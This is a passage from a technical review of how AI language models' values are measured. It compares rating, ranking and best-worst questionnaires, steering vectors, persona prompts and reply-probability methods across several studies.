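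A sign flip means models disagree about whether a text supports or opposes the value. Sign flips occurred for almost half the texts with direct ratings and still occurred for 29 percent with rankings.

Some of the improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. One judge may give higher numbers than another or use more of the scale, and rankings remove both differences. Rescaling each judge's ratings to the same mean and standard deviation would also remove them, but Kim and colleagues didn't include this simpler correction in their comparison. Each score from rankings also combines several judgments of the same text, which reduces random error.

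The last row of the table is better evidence for rankings, because shifting or stretching a judge's scores doesn't change the order of two texts. In that row, rankings still raised agreement with the human labels by 6.8 percentage points. Fewer ties and more judgments per text may have contributed, but differences in how judges use the scale can't explain the gain.

Rankings by a model judge also avoid the main weakness of forced choice for respondents. In a best-worst survey, a respondent compares different values, so their scores can't all rise. Here, the judge compares different texts on a single value. If steering makes a reply express all ten values more strongly, the reply can rank higher on every one, so a researcher could detect the general rise. However, Kim and colleagues estimate the scores separately for each value and warn that the values don't share a common scale. A text that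 scores 6 for benevolence and 4 for power isn't necessarily more benevolent than power-seeking.

Kim and colleagues score a new reply by having the judge rank it with five texts of known strength, then repeating this with two more sets. In one experiment, they scored replies from models steered on five values at once, with one strongly positive target, two weakly positive, one weakly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive target dominated the replies, and the negative targets mostly weakened a value without making the text oppose it. A measured profile can therefore differ from the intended one because steering failed, even if the measurement is accurate. Similarly, recovery in Okada and colleagues' experiment depends on how well the model plays its persona as well as on the questionnaire.

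### Sorting 140 moral statements

Zheng and colleagues used comparisons to study the structure of models' values. They had 35 people from 22 countries sort the 140 moral statements into the nine columns described earlier. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements without steering. Each model did this ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, which gave 240 sorts across the twelve models.

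The people's sorts fell into three groups. The largest, with 22 people, prioritized protecting others from suffering. Eight people emphasized decency in civic life, and five emphasized liberty and accountability. These groups barely changed when Zheng and colleagues left out one person at a time.

They then used the three human viewpoints to make one map of the 140 statements, and each model's repeated sorts to make another. They compared each model's map with the human map in two ways. The first method rotates one map to fit the other as well as possible and correlates the positions. The second correlates the distances between all pairs of statements. In both cases, 1 is a perfect match. The table shows some results at temperature 0, along with the average correlation between a model's own repeated sorts.

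| Model | Correlation between repeated sorts | Match of positions | Match of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .599 | .371 | .176 |
| GPT-5.1 | .473 | .372 | .105 |
| Qwen3-Max | .803 | .237 | .122 |
| GPT-5.2 | .728 | .186 | .029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .997 | .065 | −.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Undefined | Undefined |

No model matched the human structure closely. The highest figures at either temperature were .372 for positions and .176 for distances, and newer models didn't do consistently better than older ones. Zheng and colleagues also found that a model could resemble people in one region of the values circle but not in another.

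These low numbers are hard to interpret because of how the maps were built. The human map comes from different people with different views, while each model's map comes from ten runs of one model with the same prompt. Principal component analysis normally uses only the differences between runs, so a model's map shows which statements tend to move up or down together by chance. A model with firm priorities would sort the statements the same way every time and have no map at all, as happened with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Having each model sort the statements as many different personas would make the two maps more comparable.

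A simpler comparison avoids this problem but also found little similarity. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average sort with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. The median of these was .143 and the highest was .332. By contrast, Rozen and colleagues found rank correlations around .8 between models' and people's priorities. They ranked nineteen values, each scored as the average of three ratings, while Zheng and colleagues compared 140 single statements. Most of those statements describe things that many people would consider good, so small differences between them can change their order considerably.

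The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased it for GPT-5.1, using three runs per wording, the average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only .10 at temperature 0 and .30 at temperature 0.7. Given how much GPT-5.1 varies between runs, two averages of three runs should correlate at about .74 if the wording made no difference. Its ordering of the 140 statements therefore can't be taken as a stable set of priorities. Qwen3-8B gave the same ranking in all ten runs even at temperature 0.7, which could mean firm priorities but would also happen if it copied the order of a fixed list.

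The choice of statements limits what the study can show about Schwartz's circle. Of the 140 statements, 42 concern justice and the welfare of all people, while only one concerns hedonism. None concerns stimulation, so the study could not measure how strongly a model valued excitement.

### The missing experiment

None of these four studies gives a steered model a best-worst or ranked questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Okada and colleagues assign models profiles of personality traits, not values. Zheng and colleagues ask about values but don't steer the models. Li and colleagues neither steer models nor ask about values. Kim and colleagues use a model to rank texts, but it serves as a judge.

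A direct test would use the same steering method, model and pool of statements in every format. The 21 items in Lee and colleagues' best-worst survey would be a practical pool. Rating each item twice, once with the answer options in each order, would produce 42 answers, matching the number of choices in the survey and avoiding the imbalance in Okada and colleagues' experiment. The researcher would score the ratings both raw and centered. A third format could present 42 pairs of items, matched for desirability as far as the items allow, on a graded scale.

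The model would answer as 50 personas with known value profiles, first without steering and then under each of ten steering vectors, one per value. This gives 550 questionnaires per format (50 × 11), enough to estimate a Thurstonian model. The unsteered answers would show how well each format recovers the profiles, and the steered answers would show how much each score changes. The specific effect defined earlier would separate a value's gain under its own vector from its gain under the other nine. Because the formats use different units, the researcher would divide each effect by the standard deviation of the unsteered personas' scores in that format.

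The pattern of results would help identify what steering had changed. The table shows what should happen to each score for a target value that sounds admirable and that the model already rates above both its own average and the midpoint of the scale. These are deductions from how the scores work, and they assume that the ratings have room to move.

| What steering changes | Raw | Centered | Best-worst | Graded pairs, matched |
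|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target becomes more important | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| All ratings rise equally | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| The model uses more of the scale | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises |
| The model prefers admirable answers more strongly | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |

If centered and best-worst scores changed by similar amounts, researchers could keep the PVQ and rescore it. If the centered gain were clearly larger than the best-worst gain, the vectors would probably have made the model use more of the scale, which centering can't correct. A gain that disappeared only in the matched pairs would suggest that the model had become more likely to give admirable answers. In that case, neither centering nor ordinary forced choice would be enough.

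## Whether rescored questionnaires predict what models write

Centering and forced choice both assume that a model's answers contain the right information about its values, obscured only by how it uses the scale or by a bias toward socially desirable answers. Some researchers doubt this. If a model expresses different values when it rates portraits than when it replies to users, no rescoring of the ratings will show which values its replies express.

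### Centered answers that still don't fit the circle

In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-40 to 17 models. These included GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and several sizes of Qwen 1.5, and all have since been superseded. They treated each model as one respondent and correlated the ten values across models. Almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposed values, which they attribute to some models giving higher ratings in general. After they centered each model's scores, the correlations still didn't match Schwartz's structure.

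Ye and colleagues show these correlations only as heat maps but publish each model's scores. The table gives correlations calculated from those scores for the 15 models that answered the whole questionnaire, before and after subtracting each model's mean over the ten values.

| Pair of values | Relation in the theory | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism and benevolence | Neighbors | .44 | .66 |
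| Tradition and conformity | Neighbors | .67 | .07 |
| Stimulation and conformity | Opposed | .61 | −.21 |
| Achievement and benevolence | Opposed | .33 | .09 |
| Stimulation and tradition | Opposed | .88 | .65 |

Centering helps with some pairs of values. Stimulation and conformity now correlate negatively, as they should, and universalism and benevolence are more closely related than before. But tradition and conformity become almost unrelated, and models that prioritize tradition also tend to prioritize stimulation. Part of that last correlation comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which rated both very low. Without it, the centered correlation falls to .31, still positive when it should be negative.

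Some of these models rated all the values almost the same, so little variation remained after centering. Mistral 7B v0.1 averaged 5 on nine of the values and 4.75 on tradition, so its centered profile is nearly flat except for a slightly lower score on tradition. With only 15 respondents, a few such profiles can change a correlation considerably. It's also possible that these models don't differ from each other in the ways that people do. Rozen and colleagues recovered the circle when they asked models to role-play different priorities, so the failure here may be limited to models answering in their default role.

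### Scoring what models write

The alternative that Ye and colleagues propose replaces ratings with text. GPT-4o wrote five open questions for each value, such as whether to follow one's own vision or the team's plan on a joint project. A second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, divided each reply into short statements that express a single attitude. A classifier, which they had trained from Llama 3 8B, then judged whether each statement was relevant to a value and whether it supported or opposed it:

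statement score = probability of "supports" − probability of "opposes"

A model's score for a value is the average over the relevant statements. With this method, the correlations between Schwartz's ten values came closer to the circle his theory predicts. Ye and colleagues also tested four pairs of values from different theories that should correlate, such as Schwartz's hedonism and another theory's indulgence. These pairs correlated at .57 on average with the text method and .21 with questionnaires.

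The closer match may come partly from the classifier. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it learned during training how values relate to each other, so it could produce a coherent pattern that isn't in the replies. A test against something outside the theory would be more convincing, so they used the scores to predict which of two models had done better on a safety benchmark. Text scores predicted this correctly in 86 percent of cases and questionnaire scores in 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

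This comparison gives the text method an advantage. For this test, Ye and colleagues scored replies to 100 prompts from the safety benchmark's data, while the questionnaires were not about safety. They got the 86 percent figure using Geert Hofstede's theory of cultural values, the best of the four theories they tried, and 73 percent using Schwartz's values. Each test set contained only four models.

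### Ratings compared with the probability of real replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compare a model's PVQ ratings with the probabilities it assigns to ready-made replies, which avoids both free writing and the classifier. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so they used eight open models, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper.

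The replies come from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a different study from the one on steering vectors. It uses 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, and GPT-4o wrote five replies to each. The team first asked GPT-4o for replies that expressed particular values, but only about 11 percent expressed the intended one. They then asked for varied replies and labeled them from people's reactions. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and all 681 participants completed the PVQ-21. A reply counts as an expression of tradition, for example, if people's ratings of it had a correlation of at least .30 with their tradition scores.

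Song and colleagues present each query to a model and calculate the logarithm of the probability that it would write each reply word for word. The score for a value is then an average in two steps:

value score = mean over queries of (mean log-probability of the query's replies that express the value)

Song and colleagues ranked the ten values by this score and compared the ranking with the model's ranking on the questionnaire. They gave each questionnaire with both orders of the answer options and averaged the results. The log-probability of a whole reply is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words), and each token lowers it, so longer replies tend to score lower whatever they express. To correct for this, Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token.

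| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | .74 | .42 to .94 |
| PVQ-40 and whole-reply probabilities | .31 | −.08 to .72 |
| PVQ-21 and whole-reply probabilities | .28 | −.11 to .64 |
| PVQ-40 and per-token probabilities | −.04 | −.58 to .55 |
| PVQ-21 and per-token probabilities | −.16 | −.60 to .44 |

The .74 is a generous benchmark, because the two questionnaires share their format and much of their wording. The .31 is also uncertain, because it disappears when the effect of reply length is removed. But under both methods, a model's questionnaire answers poorly predict which replies it is likely to write.

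Differences in level or spread can't explain this gap, because neither changes the order of the values within one model, and centering would leave every correlation in the table unchanged. The models differed greatly in level. Qwen 2.5 7B's ten value scores on the PVQ-40 averaged 1.7, close to "not like me at all" for almost everything, while Qwen 3 30B's averaged 5.3. Yet the questionnaire scores agreed better with the probabilities for Qwen 2.5 7B (.45) than for Qwen 3 30B (−.08).

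The scale's upper limit may have contributed to the second result. Qwen 3 30B gave the maximum of 6 to every portrait for five of the ten values, so its answers can't be used to rank those five, even after correction. But most of the other models had few or no ties.

The direction of the disagreement varied between models for every value except power and hedonism. In all eight models, power ranked higher by reply probability than on the PVQ-40, and hedonism ranked lower. A preference for admirable answers would explain why power ranks lower on the questionnaire, since its portraits openly describe wanting wealth and control. That preference would explain the hedonism result less easily. Hedonism may rank lower by reply probability because the replies that express it are longer or less typical of what chatbots write.

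### Whether models recognize what an item measures

Song and colleagues suspect that models recognize which value a portrait is about and answer accordingly. On the PVQ-40, portraits for the same value received similar ratings. The value a portrait measures explained 53 percent of the variation between items on average, compared with 23 percent when they shuffled the labels. For the replies, it explained about 4 percent of the variation, no more than shuffled labels did.

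They then showed seven of the models each item with the definition of a value and asked whether the item measured it. The models' average F1 score was .69 for the PVQ-40 and .09 for queries paired with replies. This difference is partly due to how the researchers labeled the two sets. Schwartz wrote each portrait to describe a value, while the researchers labeled a reply with a value only because people who hold that value tend to agree with the reply. The questions also differed slightly. Only the one about replies asked what the text "primarily" measured.

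Song and colleagues ran a more direct test by rewording the portraits, replacing general statements with concrete behavior. For example, a person who wants to live in secure surroundings became one who double-checks the locks before bed, and a person who thinks people should always follow rules became one who waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. The table shows what changed, on average over the eight models.

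| Measure | Original PVQ-40 | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Models' recognition of the value (F1) | .70 | .63 |
| Variation between items explained by the value | 53% | 43% |
| Rank correlation with whole-reply probabilities | .31 | .42 |

All three measures moved slightly in the direction Song and colleagues expected. Ratings became less consistent in only five of the eight models, and the average change was not significant (p = .078). The models still identified most of the values, so the rewording removed only some of the clues. The evidence is stronger for personality, where rewording a Big Five questionnaire halved the explained variation and reduced it in every model.

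Consistency could also be lower because whether someone locks the door twice depends on habits and circumstances as well as on how much they value security. Concrete items like this may produce less consistent answers even from respondents who never guess what the items measure. Song and colleagues didn't give both versions to people, which would have shown how much the new wording alone lowers consistency.

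If the problem is that models recognize which value each portrait represents, changing the response format won't remove it. A model that can identify one portrait as being about power and another as being about benevolence can still do so when the two are paired. Matching the two for desirability removes appearances as a reason to prefer one, but it doesn't prevent the model from identifying the values.

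The effect of instruction tuning also suggests that training can change ratings and replies differently. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. Raw PVQ-40 scores for benevolence and universalism rose by about one point on average, though part of this could reflect a general rise across all values. To compare whole profiles, they standardized the ten scores of each version and calculated how much each value had moved. The changes in reply probabilities were similar across models, with an average cosine similarity of .78, but within a model they had no consistent relation to the changes on the questionnaire (−.10). Because the scores were standardized, neither a shift nor a stretch of the scale could explain this mismatch.

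### Personas that change ratings and replies differently

To test a change made by prompting, Song and colleagues gave seven of the models eight demographic personas. The prompt for one of them told the model that it was 80 years old or older and should think, behave and talk accordingly. They centered every profile on the mean of its ten values, then subtracted the profile of the same model without a persona:

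persona shift = centered score with the persona − centered score without it

For comparison, they used 37,398 respondents from the European Social Survey. They centered each person's scores in the same way and subtracted the full sample's average from each group's average. If old people in Europe prioritize tradition more than Europeans in general, a model playing an old person should prioritize it more than the same model does by default.

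The table compares the models' average shifts with the human differences. The similarity is 1 if the ten shifts follow the human pattern exactly and −1 if they reverse it. Parentheses show how many of the ten values moved in the right direction.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 (7) | −.59 (3) |
| Female | .06 (6) | .62 (7) |
| Aged 20 to 39 | .95 (10) | −.26 (2) |
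| Aged 80 or older | .89 (9) | .05 (7) |
| Right-wing | .70 (7) | −.69 (2) |
| Left-wing | .86 (10) | .65 (9) |
| Below university education | .53 (8) | −.40 (4) |
| University education | .10 (5) | .35 (6) |
| Average similarity, total matches | .60 (62 of 80) | −.03 (40 of 80) |

The PVQ-21 matched the human direction in 55 of 80 cases. Both questionnaires therefore did better than chance, while the probabilities matched exactly half the time. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would conclude that the personas worked. These shifts are already centered, so a steering effect can survive centering and still not appear in what the model is likely to write.

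The questionnaires also exaggerated the differences. Relative to the spread of the unprompted profile, the average shift was 0.67 on the PVQ-40, compared with 0.20 for the human groups and 0.37 for the reply probabilities. *Value Portrait* reports that GPT-4o similarly made political groups differ far more in their values than they really do. GPT-4o rated realistic replies in that study instead of writing them, so realistic content didn't prevent the exaggeration.

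Song and colleagues interpret the mixed signs in the last column as a lack of any coherent direction, but the numbers better fit another explanation, that any persona prompt moves the probabilities in the same way, whichever gender it names. Men and women together make up the whole survey sample, so where men score above its average, women score below it. A shift that is the same for both prompts will therefore match one group's difference from the average wherever it opposes the other's, and the matches for the two groups will add up to ten.

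The results look very much like this. The similarities are −.59 for the male persona and .62 for the female one, with 3 and 7 matches. The two education groups, which also make up almost the whole sample, have similarities of −.40 and .35, with 4 and 6 matches. The political groups show nearly the same pattern, but the comparison is less exact because it excludes people in the political center. A match rate of one half could therefore come from a strong effect that all persona prompts share, which could hide a weaker effect of the particular persona.

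Centering doesn't remove a change in particular values that recurs under every prompt. Comparing each persona with its opposite would:

persona contrast = centered score as a man − centered score as a woman

The corresponding human figure is the difference between men and women. If this contrast also failed to match, there would be much better evidence that the personas don't affect what models write the way they affect ratings.

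Demographic personas are also an indirect form of steering. Telling a model that it is 80 years old doesn't tell it to value tradition, and the human groups themselves differ only a little. An instruction that names a value, or a vector built for it, might affect the model's writing more reliably. Steering vectors for power and benevolence moved a model's actions in text-based games in opposite directions, so the failure of demographic personas doesn't mean that every questionnaire gain is unrelated to behavior.

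### How far the replies can stand in for writing

A fixed reply is only a proxy for what a model writes. Song and colleagues place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing, because it shows which of five given replies are more probable but not whether the model would produce any of them. To check, they had each model write ten replies of its own to every query, then ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable fixed reply had a median rank of 4, which suggests that the fixed set usually contained a plausible reply.

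However, the result varied widely between models. For GPT-OSS, the best fixed reply usually ranked first. For both sizes of Gemma 3, its median rank was 11, so typically all ten of the model's own replies were more probable than any of the fixed ones. The value scores for Gemma 3 therefore compare replies that it would rarely write. A low correlation with the questionnaire could then mean that the fixed replies are a poor sample of the model's writing, rather than that its ratings are misleading.

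Song and colleagues tested whether questionnaire answers and replies are related in people, using 559 of those who had rated the replies. They divided them into five groups, used four groups to determine which values each reply expressed, and then tried to predict the fifth group's ratings. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profile, and randomly reassigning the profiles rarely produced so strong a relationship (p = .001). This gives some reason to expect a relationship in models too.

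But the relationship was very weak. The partial correlation between a person's match with a reply and their rating of it was .06, equivalent to less than half a percent of the remaining variation, and was detectable only because there were more than 24,000 ratings. This correlation is for single ratings, while the .31 for models compares whole profiles, so comparing them doesn't show whether questionnaires predict people better than they predict models. The tasks also differed, since people rated the replies as they had rated the portraits, while models assigned probabilities to the replies.

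The PVQ and the reply probabilities therefore differ in both content (portraits versus realistic replies) and task (rating versus writing). The original scoring of *Value Portrait* could separate these differences. Han and colleagues asked models to rate how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, on the PVQ's six-point scale, and subtracted each model's mean rating. A researcher could collect these ratings from the same eight models and compare them with the PVQ results and the reply probabilities. If the ratings agreed with the PVQ but not with the probabilities, this would show that the problem lies in asking models to rate themselves. Agreement with the probabilities would suggest that the problem is the portraits, and a questionnaire with more realistic items might be enough.
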